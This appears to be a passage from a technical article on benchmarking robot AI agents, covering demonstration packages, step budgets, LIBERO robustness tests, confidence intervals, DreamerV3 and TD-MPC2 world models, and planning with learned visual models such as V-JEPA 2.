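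The effect of the demonstrations is clearest on SIMPLE, a benchmark for a humanoid robot, because Cai and colleagues ran the same 120 attempts with and without the package at the official limit. The model succeeded in 85 attempts (70.8%) without the package and 109 (90.8%) with it. It succeeded in 28 attempts only with the package and in 4 only without it, a difference far too large to be chance. Even with the package, the model did worse when the target object started in a new position, succeeding in 31 of 40 attempts compared with 78 of 80 at the two easier levels.

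Extra steps could make up for missing demonstrations on some of these tasks. In the 80 attempts with complete results under every condition, the larger step budget raised the model's successes without the package from 65 to 79. The model also succeeded 79 times with the package.

The benefit of demonstrations on RoboDojo is less certain. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6%, slightly above the 23.1% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in their earlier test without demonstrations, but the newer score comes from only five attempts per task. On the eight tasks that have no demonstrations of their own, the model used a package built from other tasks and scored 15.0%, compared with 31.0% in the earlier test. The two tests used different set-ups, so this doesn't prove that the package did harm, but there is no sign that it helped on unfamiliar tasks.

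### What extra steps cost

Language models process text and images in small units called tokens, which Cai and colleagues estimate cost about one dollar per million. By that estimate, an average RoboDojo attempt cost about $12 at the official limit and $39 with the larger budget. The cost per success barely changed, from roughly $45 to $47, because the number of successes also tripled. But when the model had to store a laptop and headphones, all five attempts with the larger budget failed, after an average of almost 19 hours and 138 million tokens.

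Simulators usually pause while the model computes. RoboDojo's official limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. A physical robot stays switched on during that time, and someone has to supervise it. In tests on a humanoid robot, computing took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial lasted more than an hour.

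Failed attempts can also end a trial on a real robot. When a gripper presses too hard on a table or a socket, the robot's safety system may stop the arm, which the model cannot recover from. Partly for this reason, GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug on three real robots. Repeated grasping heated one robot hand to 62 °C, the limit the model had set, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers with another robot. A simulated test that allows ten times as many steps may therefore allow more attempts than a physical robot could make before it stops or overheats.

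Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment with a clock that keeps running while the agent thinks and acts. In one run, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the agent didn't turn off the burner until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

Testers can pause the simulator while the model thinks, which leaves speed out of the score. They can also let it run in real time, which includes speed but makes the score depend on the hardware and on how busy the model's servers are. A third option is to advance the simulator's clock by a fixed amount per token, which makes the test repeatable, but the delays no longer match those of a deployed robot.

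### Is the extra help fair?

A policy that trains on a hundred recordings of a task has more information than a model that sees only the instruction, so giving the model the same recordings makes the comparison more even. There is also a reason to allow extra steps, since official limits are often based on how quickly skilled demonstrators finish. Bench2Dex allows 1.5 times the expert's time, and BEHAVIOR allows 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. Under such limits, a slow agent that would eventually succeed gets the same score of zero as one that would never succeed.

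On the other hand, a model with demonstrations may adapt a recorded motion instead of working out how to act in the scene, and people who want a robot to do a new job often have no recordings to give it. The published policies ran only at the official step limits, and some might also improve with more steps. In the navigation tests, Cai and colleagues gave the larger budget only to failed attempts and kept the better result for each, which can raise a score even if the extra steps don't help.

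It seems reasonable to compare GPT-6 Astra with trained policies when both have had demonstrations and both stop at the official limit. On that basis, it beats the best published policy on DexJoCo, 78.2% to 40.3%, and ties on Bench2Dex, 25.6% to 25.5%. On RoboDojo, its 27.6% is slightly below the best policy's 29.6%. The study also lists 54.2% at the official limit, but the model worked with a learned policy to get that result. The 81.9% with extra steps shows what the model can eventually do, but it doesn't belong in the same ranking.

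### Changing the scenes in LIBERO

Demonstrations help most when the test closely resembles them, but a policy can then score well by repeating what it has memorised. Zhou and colleagues concluded that scores above 90% on the standard version of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, "largely reflect rote memorization". LIBERO-PRO changes the scenes and instructions to expose this. π0.5, a well-known VLA, scored between 1% and 38% on LIBERO-PRO's eight sets of tasks, averaging 11%.

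*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) varied seven conditions separately. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), the camera test shifts the camera's position and angle, the robot-start test changes the arm's initial pose, and the layout test moves the objects that matter for the task. The language test rewords the instruction, for instance from "pick up" to "grasp". The other three tests change the lighting, the background and the image noise.

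The table compares two older VLAs from that study with two systems from 2026. *ΔWAM* describes a world action model, which jointly predicts the robot's actions and how the scene will change. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* describes MCF-Proto, a VLA that expresses its motions in a local coordinate frame chosen based on the current images, instead of in fixed world coordinates.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM | MCF-Proto |
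|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 69.7% |
| Robot start | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% | 66.0% |
| Language | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 58.4% | 82.1% |

The newer systems are much more robust than OpenVLA, but changes in geometry still lower their performance more than changes in background. *RoboSeed* (2026) found the same pattern in another VLA, which scored 96.8% on standard LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. On LIBERO-Plus, the model scored about 94% to 95% under new lighting and backgrounds, but only 65.7% with a shifted camera and 60.8% with a new starting pose. The categories may differ in difficulty, so these gaps don't prove that geometry is the cause.

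An overall score can hide a serious weakness. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored about 70% overall but 9.8% when the camera moved. Overall scores also need checking against the category scores. *ΔWAM* reports a total of 87.8%, but the average of its seven category scores would be 83.9% even if the image noise score were perfect. The total gives equal weight to each test case rather than each category, which could explain the gap only if the categories differed greatly in size.

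Training data is another condition to report. Under the official rules, as *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes them, a model trains only on standard LIBERO and is then tested on the changed scenes. But LIBERO-Plus also comes with 14,347 recorded episodes, and training on those exposes a model to the kinds of change used in the test. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer robustness test, compares each policy's score with its own score on unchanged scenes, which helps separate sensitivity to change from generally weak performance.

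GPT-6 Astra's 98.3% on LIBERO-PRO suggests that it does not depend on a memorised layout. Its package contained no coordinates or action sequences from the test scenes, but it did include notes on the benchmark's two families of changes, which π0.5 did not have. On one changed task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, the model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at the official limit.

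### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose an agent succeeds in 11 of 50 attempts. Its observed success rate is 22%, but another 50 attempts would probably give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and is calculated as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.22 and *n* = 50, the centre is 0.240 and the margin is 0.112, so the interval runs from about 13% to 35%. An agent with a true rate of 15% and one with a true rate of 33% could both plausibly produce this result.

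Smaller samples give much wider intervals. Many of the 100% scores on individual RoboDojo tasks come from only five attempts, which gives an interval from 57% to 100%. For 9 successes in 10, the interval is 60% to 98%, and for 7 in 10 it is 40% to 89%. The small experiments with depth and gripper information are therefore more useful for deciding what to test next than for measuring an effect. A tester can learn more from a limited number of attempts by running both conditions on identical scenes and counting the scenes where the results differ, as the SIMPLE comparison makes possible.

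The earlier RoboDojo test without demonstrations had 2,100 attempts, 50 on each of 42 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 88% of its attempts at stacking blocks and in none at 16 other tasks. The overall success rate of 23.1% is therefore a less precise measure of general ability than 2,100 independent tests would give, which would have a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points. Fifty more failures to plug in a charger would make it more certain that GPT-6 Astra can't do that task, but would reveal little about its chances on a new one.

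To estimate how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, the tester should treat the 42 task averages as the sample. These vary so much that the margin grows to about 9 points, for a range of 14% to 32%. The 2,100 attempts estimate this broader score only about as precisely as 90 independent attempts would. Even this range assumes that the tasks were chosen at random, but the designers picked them, and all 42 share one simulator and one type of robot. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow the range, so a tester with time for another thousand attempts would do better to spread them over new tasks.

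## Testing agents that learn a world model from reward

GPT-6 Astra is already trained when a test begins, but an agent that learns from reward usually starts with random network weights, so the tester has to train it first. Its score depends on the reward, the training scenes and the number of actions it may try. Training makes these agents slow to test, but it allows clean experiments because the tester can control every image the agent receives.

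### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent, trains its world model on its own recorded attempts. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, lay out the model's parts. At each time step *t*:

1. An encoder turns the image oₜ into a list of numbers eₜ.
2. A recurrent network computes a memory hₜ from the previous latent state and the previous action.
3. A dynamics predictor uses hₜ alone to predict zₜ, a second list of numbers that describes the current scene.
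4. Another network computes zₜ from both hₜ and eₜ, so this version takes the new image into account. Together, hₜ and zₜ form the latent state sₜ.
5. From sₜ, a decoder reconstructs the image, and two small networks predict the reward rₜ and a continuation flag cₜ, which is 1 if the attempt goes on and 0 if it has ended.

In the block task, hₜ would have to encode that a block went behind the cup, because the current image no longer shows the block.

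Training adjusts all these networks to reduce a single number, the loss. For each time step, it is

image loss + prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss,

with the four terms defined as follows:

- image loss = −log p(oₜ | sₜ)
- prediction loss = −log p(rₜ | sₜ) − log p(cₜ | sₜ)
- dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])
- representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The first two terms are small when the model gives a high probability to what happened. In the other two, p is the distribution of zₜ predicted from memory alone, q is the one computed with the image, and KL measures how much they differ. In each of these terms, training leaves the distribution marked sg unchanged. So the dynamics loss pulls the prediction towards the image-based version, while the representation loss makes the image-based version easier to predict. Neither loss has any effect once the difference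 falls below 1.

The actor network, which chooses the actions, then trains on predicted sequences of 15 steps, each starting from a latent state in the recorded experience. The critic network estimates the total reward still to come, including whatever lies beyond those 15 steps. It learns to predict the return

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's own estimate, γ is about 0.997 and makes later rewards count slightly less, and λ is 0.95 and sets how far the target relies on predicted rewards instead of the critic's next estimate. The actor's loss is

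−[A × log π(aₜ | sₜ) + η × H],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the actor chooses action aₜ. A is the return minus the critic's estimate, scaled down when returns vary widely. If an imagined grasp of the second block brings more reward than the critic had estimated, A is positive and the actor becomes more likely to choose that grasp. H measures how varied the actor's choices are, and its small weight η keeps the actor from settling too early on one action.

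### How TD-MPC2 differs

TD-MPC2 has no decoder and never reconstructs an image. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, give its dynamics loss as

‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − sg(h(xₜ₊₁))‖²,

where x is the image, h is the encoder, z = h(x) is the latent state and d is the dynamics model. In other words, the latent state predicted for the next step should match the encoding of the next image. TD-MPC2 adds a loss for predicting reward and another for predicting value, the total reward to come. It sums all three over a short recorded sequence, giving later steps less weight.

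The encoder could trivially minimize the dynamics loss by turning every image into the same list of numbers, which would make the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless. Predicting reward and value discourages this, because both depend on what is in the scene. Morihira and colleagues say TD-MPC2 also relies on randomly shifted copies of its training images to prevent this collapse.

The two designs also need different diagnostic tools. A tester can decode DreamerV3's predicted latent state into a picture and check whether the second block is still in it. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so the tester has to train a separate small network, called a probe, to read object positions from the latent state.

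### The same puzzle with more pictures

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, found a neat way to make seeing harder without making the task itself harder. They cut a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid, leave one space empty and shuffle the tiles, and the agent slides them until the photograph is whole again. Each training run draws a fixed pool of photographs, and each attempt uses one of them. The moves, the rules and the roughly 181,000 possible arrangements never change. If learning slows down as the pool grows, the cause must be the images.

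The agent receives only the picture, but its reward depends on how far the tiles are from their correct places, so privileged state enters training through the reward. This is common in reinforcement learning and doesn't invalidate the test, but testers should report it because learning would be much harder if the agent were rewarded only for finishing the puzzle.

The table shows how many moves, in millions, each agent needed to reach an 80% success rate, averaged over five runs. SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods that have no world model.

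| Agent | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| DreamerV3, encoder not trained by reconstruction | 1.13 | 1.79 | 2.57 |
| SAC | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| SAC with random colour changes in training | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 1.75 | 7.80 | 9.73 |

de Oliveira and colleagues write that DreamerV3 outperformed every version of SAC at every pool size, but their figures contradict this. SAC with colour changes learned faster at all three sizes, and plain SAC was faster with one or five images. DreamerV3's advantage appears with larger pools. PPO failed at 20 images and plain SAC at 50, while DreamerV3 still learned well with 50 and made some progress with 100. The version of SAC with colour changes did not take part in that comparison, so nobody knows whether it would have kept up. In preliminary runs with 10,000 to 20,000 images, DreamerV3 learned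 nothing useful.

All the agents had a success rate close to zero on photographs outside the training pool, even after training on as many as 100 images. To solve a new photograph, an agent has to work out where each tile belongs from the tiles' edges and contents, as a person does with a jigsaw. An agent that trains on ten photographs can instead memorise where each tile of those photographs goes, so only a test on new images can distinguish the two abilities.

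On a familiar image, DreamerV3 can learn near-optimal solutions. When it first solved the single-image puzzle reliably, it needed 126 moves on average. After the full 10 million training moves, it needed 23.5, close to the optimal average of 22. It also learned a larger 4 × 4 puzzle with one image faster than the other agents, reaching 80% success after 2.26 million training moves, compared with 8.14 million for SAC and 24.46 million for PPO.

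### Puzzles without the vision problem

A tester can also remove the images. *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) turns 40 logic puzzles, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, into reinforcement-learning tasks. Each task can give the agent either a picture of the game or the internal game state. In the main comparison, all agents used the internal state and got a reward only at the end of an attempt.

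DreamerV3 solved 62.7% of the puzzle instances at the easiest settings. This figure is sometimes useful as a measure of how well it learns rules, but it is not a result about vision. The comparison between pictures and internal state used only versions of PPO. TRPO, an older and simpler method without a world model, solved more instances than DreamerV3, at 70.8%. DreamerV3 found the shortest solutions on average, but they still took 1,334 steps, compared with an estimated 217 for a good strategy.

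DreamerV3's success rate dropped sharply on slightly larger puzzles. In Netslide, where the player slides rows and columns to connect a network, it solved every 2 × 3 puzzle but only 22.4% of the 3 × 3 ones. It had the exact state in both cases, so poor vision can't explain the drop. If an agent fails even when given the true state, better image processing alone is unlikely to help, which is the main reason to run that test first.

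### Picking the odd one out

Robot tasks add motor control. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) tests this separately from choosing the right object. In one set of tasks, a simulated arm has to reach, push or pick up a red object. In the other, the target is the object whose colour differs from the rest, so the agent has to compare objects to choose one. Both sets require much the same movements.

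The SOLD paper compares its agent, SOLD, with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Like Dreamer, SOLD trains in predicted sequences. Its latent state is divided into slots, each of which learns to represent one object or one part of the robot. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red object | 87.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
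| Reach the reddest object | 45.6% | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Push the red block | 97.1% | 72.7% | 82.8% |
| Pick up the red block | 96.7% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Reach the odd one out | 14.6% | 31.4% | 91.8% |
| Reach the only colour that appears once | 13.9% | 15.7% | 69.6% |
| Push the odd one out | 70.0% | 12.2% | 80.6% |
| Pick up the odd one out | 33.9% | 9.8% | 56.4% |

Scores on the red objects show that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could control the arm, but both had trouble finding the odd one out. Each odd-one-out scene has three to five objects, so an agent that reached for one at random would succeed about 26% of the time if scenes with three, four and five objects were equally common. TD-MPC2 did only slightly better than that, and DreamerV3 did worse. However, DreamerV3 pushed the odd block to its goal 70% of the time, so it can learn to compare colours in at least one setting. Its 33.9% success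 rate for picking up the odd block is hard to interpret because the standard deviation across runs was 36 points.

Mosbach and colleagues found good evidence that the slots helped. When they replaced the slots with a single latent state for the whole scene, the average on the four odd-one-out tasks fell from 74.6% to 6.9%, although that version had about five times as many parameters. But SOLD needs extra data, because its image network first trains on about a million frames of random robot movement. The tasks also test relations of colour rather than position, so an agent could do well on all of them without being able to find the second block from the left.

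### LIBERO-Long

*LaDi-WM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer household tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. With ten demonstrations per task, DreamerV3 succeeded in 33.5% of attempts and TD-MPC2 in 37.0%. With all the demonstrations, the rates rose to 39.3% and 46.8%.

Neither agent learned these tasks from reward alone. The researchers first trained the policies to copy the demonstrations, and they designed a dense reward, which gives feedback throughout an attempt. A different policy, trained only to copy ten demonstrations per task, scored 40.8%, slightly more than either agent. But that policy used features from large pretrained vision networks, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning from reward hurt performance. Huang and colleagues also wrongly describe TD-MPC2 as an agent trained to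 reconstruct images, which makes it less certain that they set it up well.

World models trained without reward can also help on this benchmark. Huang and colleagues trained one on recordings of other tasks and gave the copying policy the predicted result of its planned actions before it acted. The success rate rose from 40.8% to 68.7%.

### When the target covers only a few pixels

The image loss weights all pixels equally. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a 3 × 3 pixel target covers 0.2% of the area. A model that omits the target can still get the other 99.8% of pixels right, so training on this loss does little to make it represent the target, even if the whole task depends on it.

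*Masked World Models for Visual Control* (Seo, Hafner and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer. In an RLBench task, a robot arm had to reach a position marked by a small red block. DreamerV2 succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers decoded its predictions into pictures, the block was missing or in the wrong place. For their own agent, they trained the image network separately and hid most of the image features during that training, so the network had to learn to fill in fine detail. This agent kept track of the block and succeeded more than 80% of the time.

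Morihira and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem in 2026, called DMC-Subtle. It shrinks the most important objects in five standard control tasks without changing the physics. For example, the ball that must land in a cup is a twelfth of its usual size, the pole on a moving cart is a twentieth of its usual width, and the target for a two-jointed arm is a third of its usual size.

Their agent, R2-Dreamer, keeps most of DreamerV3 but replaces the image loss with

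Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Here, C holds the correlations between the image encoding and a version of it computed from the latent state. The first sum makes each number in the encoding match its counterpart in the computed version, and the second reduces redundancy between different numbers. The loss doesn't depend on how many pixels an object covers. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the standard tasks, but clearly outperformed the competing agents on DMC-Subtle. Its success there also serves as a control, since it shows that the shrunken objects are still visible enough to solve the tasks. Adding random image shifts made R2-Dreamer worse on DMC-Subtle, probably because they disturb the few pixels that matter.

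Reconstruction can still help. In the sliding puzzles, DreamerV3 learned more slowly when reconstruction no longer trained its encoder. Every tile matters in these puzzles and the tiles fill the picture, so reconstructing the picture accurately also captures the state of the puzzle. A tester who suspects that an agent is missing a small target can enlarge the target and change nothing else. If success rises sharply, the agent probably had trouble seeing the target at its original size.

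### When the scene looks different

A new background or different lighting can make an agent fail even when the objects are large and in familiar places. According to Park and colleagues, the encoder first turns the unfamiliar image into a latent state unlike any in training. The dynamics model then predicts the next state from that one, and each later state from its own previous prediction, so the error can grow with every step of the rollout.

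The agents trained on clean scenes and were then tested, without further training, under seven kinds of visual change. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, TD-MPC2 collected an average reward of 599 per attempt, DreamerV3 collected 635, and VIGOR, a modified TD-MPC2, collected 778. On four robot-arm tasks, including opening a door and fitting a peg into a hole, TD-MPC2 collected 40, DreamerV3 64, and VIGOR 132.

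VIGOR blends other pictures into half of each batch of training images. The dynamics model must predict the same future latent states from these images as from ordinary ones, and a further loss keeps the encodings of both kinds of image close together. Simply blending pictures into all the training images reached only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the control tasks.

Park and colleagues' scores only weakly support their argument that growing errors make agents with world models more vulnerable than agents without them. DrQ-v2, which has no world model and no special protection against visual change, scored 626 on the control tasks, between TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. On the arm tasks it scored 41, about the same as TD-MPC2. The argument also fits TD-MPC2 better than DreamerV3, because TD-MPC2 plans ahead at every step and DreamerV3 doesn't. However, DreamerV3's memory can still carry an error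 from one step to the next.

To find which stage is at fault, a tester can give the agent two renders of the same scene, one clean and one changed. If the two latent states differ greatly at the first step, the encoder is the problem. If they start close and drift apart under the same actions, the dynamics model is amplifying a small error. Distances between latent states mean little by themselves, so the tester should compare them with the usual distance between two different scenes.

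### High reward from a poor model

An agent can also earn a high reward with a world model that predicts badly. It gets a new image after every action, so it can correct its course before a bad prediction does much damage. It may also have learned responses that work well in familiar situations without accurate long-range prediction.

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, proposed a direct test called latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The tester records a sequence of actions and images. The model receives the start of the sequence and all the actions, and predicts the latent state *H* steps later without seeing any images in between. The tester then lets the encoder process the real images up to that step and compares the two results:

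LRC(H) = R²(h(x≤H, a<H), ẑH).

Here, ẑH is the predicted latent state, and h(x≤H, a<H) is the one computed from the real images and actions. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance of the true values. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon, and a model that always predicts the average latent state scores 0%.

A high LRC doesn't prove that the model represents everything that matters, because a latent state that leaves out half the scene may be very easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to read positions and velocities from the latent state. A low LRC doesn't show whether the encoder or the dynamics model caused it. In one demonstration, the researchers kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, and LRC fell sharply while the reward stayed high.

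The agents tested were DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which learns to predict latent states without reward and then plans with the trained model. Each agent trained either on camera images or on the true state, which includes velocities. The table shows the results for CartPole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The velocity error is the error of a probe that predicts velocity from the latent state, as a percentage of its error when trained on shuffled answers. A value near 100% means the latent state contains essentially no information about velocity.

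| Agent and input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3, images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3, images and true velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2, images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2, images and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM, images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
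| LeWM, images and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

With images, all three agents represented velocity much less accurately. Across the study's three environments, probes recovered positions with errors of mostly 0% to 7%, but velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%. A single image doesn't show velocity, so an agent has to infer it from several frames. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM got only one frame instead of three, their velocity errors rose to about 130%.

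Supplying the true velocities at the start of the rollout raised TD-MPC2's LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed. LeWM's predictions from images were accurate over ten steps, but it collected a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it trained on the true state. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short predictions were not enough to plan the whole movement. DreamerV3 did not benefit from the extra velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect that the way they added the velocities created a mismatch between the two versions of zₜ, so this result may be due to the intervention rather than to DreamerV3 itself.

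Missing velocity was only part of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers gave LeWM the complete state but scrambled it with a reversible mathematical function, so no information was lost. LeWM solved CartPole only with no scrambling or a single layer of it. With two or three layers, both its predictions and its reward were poor.

The other two environments were a swinging pendulum and a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. All three are deterministic, and three to six numbers describe the whole state. None involves grasping, several movable objects or anything hidden from view. A poor LRC in such a simple setting is a serious concern, but a good one would be little evidence that a model could handle a table full of blocks. The test sequences also came from random actions, which may lead to situations that a trained agent seldom meets, so the scores could understate how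 well a model predicts when the trained agent chooses the actions.

Whether a low LRC matters depends on what the agent is for. If an agent only has to put the second block behind the cup, its success rate on new layouts is the measure that matters, and its world model can ignore the other four blocks. But someone who wants to reuse the model to move the fourth block needs it to predict all five.

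### What Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play

The strongest evidence that a Dreamer agent can model a complicated visual world comes from the video game Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, whose world model is a video-prediction network with 2 billion parameters. Unlike DreamerV3, it trained entirely on recordings, without playing the game.

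A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, which tested the model separately from the agent. The model generated each new frame in response to the person's mouse and keyboard. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back again. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model, which often filled the scene with structures the person had never built. This test is less precise than LRC, but it covers far more kinds of interaction, and a person quickly notices when a block appears from nowhere.

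The agent then had to find diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It had 60 minutes in a new, randomly generated world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts (95% interval about 0.3% to 1.4%). A VLA that Hafner and colleagues trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts.

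During the diamond test, a fixed sequence of prompts told the agent which intermediate item to work on next, so the result doesn't measure whether the agent can plan the order of steps. The agent still had to find the materials, use the tools and operate the crafting menus from images alone, which is a demanding test of perception and control.

Dreamer 4 needed 2,541 hours of recorded human play, or about 183 million frames, along with the players' actions and a log of game events that supplied the rewards. The agent needed less data to learn the sliding puzzles, but it had to collect that data by acting. At one move per second, the 1.44 million moves that DreamerV3 made to learn ten images would take a physical robot almost 17 days of nonstop operation.

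Most of the recordings might not need action labels, which would make such data much easier to collect for robots. When Hafner and colleagues gave the world model the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predicted frames improved 85% or 100% as much as with all the labels, depending on how similarity to the real frames was measured. With 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%. The agent that found diamonds had the actions for all the recordings, so its success rate with fewer labels is unknown. The world model also sometimes blurs or changes items in the player's inventory. It works from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a robot that had to remember for half a minute which block it had put behind a cup would need a longer memory.

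## Testing agents that plan with a learned visual model

Unlike Dreamer, an agent that uses model-predictive control (MPC) searches for its next action during the attempt. A tester can therefore give it a new goal, usually a picture of the finished scene, without retraining it. But the agent needs time to search before every action, and it needs a score for how close each predicted outcome is to the goal. If the score is poor, the agent can fail even when its predictions are right.

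### The planning loop

The agent chooses each action in six steps:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a latent state *z* and the goal image into a latent state *g*.
2. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random.
3. For each sequence *a*, the world model predicts P(*z*, *a*), the latent state at the end of the sequence.
4. The planner scores each sequence by the distance ‖P(*z*, *a*) − *g*‖, where lower is better.
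5. It keeps the best few sequences and refits its sampling distribution to them. It then repeats steps 2 to 5 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method. Suppose an action is just a distance to move right. In the first round, the planner draws 100 distances centred on zero. If the ten best average 3 cm, the second round draws from a narrower range around 3 cm. After a few rounds, the planner uses the centre of that range as its plan. The method needs only predictions and scores, so it works with almost any world model. But it can settle on a mediocre plan if the best plan is very different from the sequences that scored well in the first round.

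Visual foresight, from 2017, is an early version of this loop. It predicts future video frames and compares them with the goal picture. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) uses it to look ten frames ahead and, in some tasks, scores each frame by its pixel differences from the goal. A small block has very little effect on this score, as with DreamerV3's image loss. DINO-WM, from 2024, compares features instead of pixels. It keeps a pretrained image network, DINOv2, frozen and learns only how actions change that network's features (Liu, Cui and Desingh, *PILOT*, 2026).

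V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2, applies the same idea with an encoder trained on internet video. The encoder turns each image into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. A separate predictor learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which weren't labeled with the task or whether the attempt succeeded. *V-JEPA 2* reports tests on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials with a cup and 65% with a box, with 20 trials for each object. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. Pick-and-place includes a grasp, so the two kinds of test can't have been equally hard.

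The pick-and-place results depended on the three goal pictures the researchers supplied, because the planner looked only one step ahead and each step covered at most about 13 cm. It worked toward the picture of the grasp for four steps, the next picture for ten and the last for four. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, or about five minutes for the whole task. When the researchers ran the same loop with Cosmos, a video-generation model, planning took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and every pick-and-place trial failed.

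The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one. The model gets no camera calibration and often can't see the robot's base, so it has to infer from the image which way a command will move the gripper. In one reaching test, the move with the best score went in the right direction but only half as far as the correct one. The planner can make up for an error like that when it gets new images.

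### Why the planner leaves the block behind

Suppose a gripper moves along a line in 2 cm steps. It starts at 10 cm, a block lies at 0 cm, and the goal picture shows both at 20 cm. The block sticks to the gripper on contact. The score is the sum of their distances from 20 cm, so the starting score is 10 + 20 = 30.

| Steps taken | Score when going straight to 20 cm | Score when fetching the block first |
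|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 0 |

Even with perfect predictions, a planner with a five-step rollout compares scores of 20 and 40 and leaves the block behind. Looking again doesn't help, because once the gripper is at 20 cm, every move away raises the score. From there, the planner would have to look 16 steps ahead, instead of 11 at the start, to find that fetching the block leads to a better score.

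With an 11-step rollout, the correct plan scores best but is hard to find. If the gripper can move left, move right or stay, there are 243 five-step sequences and 177,147 eleven-step sequences. Only one of the eleven-step sequences scores below 20. In the first round of the cross-entropy method, the best random sequences would almost certainly drift to the right, so the next round would search in the wrong direction.

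A subgoal at the block solves the problem with less computation. If the first target shows the gripper and the block both at 0, every step to the left improves the score. Once the gripper holds the block, the planner can return to the original target, and every step to the right reduces both distances. That target is ten steps away, twice the planning horizon, but the planner can still reach it because the rest of the route has no detour.

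### How far ahead planners can rank actions

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how distant a target can be before the scores stop helping a real planner. The researchers trained the same kind of small predictor on five frozen encoders: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. Most of their tests use Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

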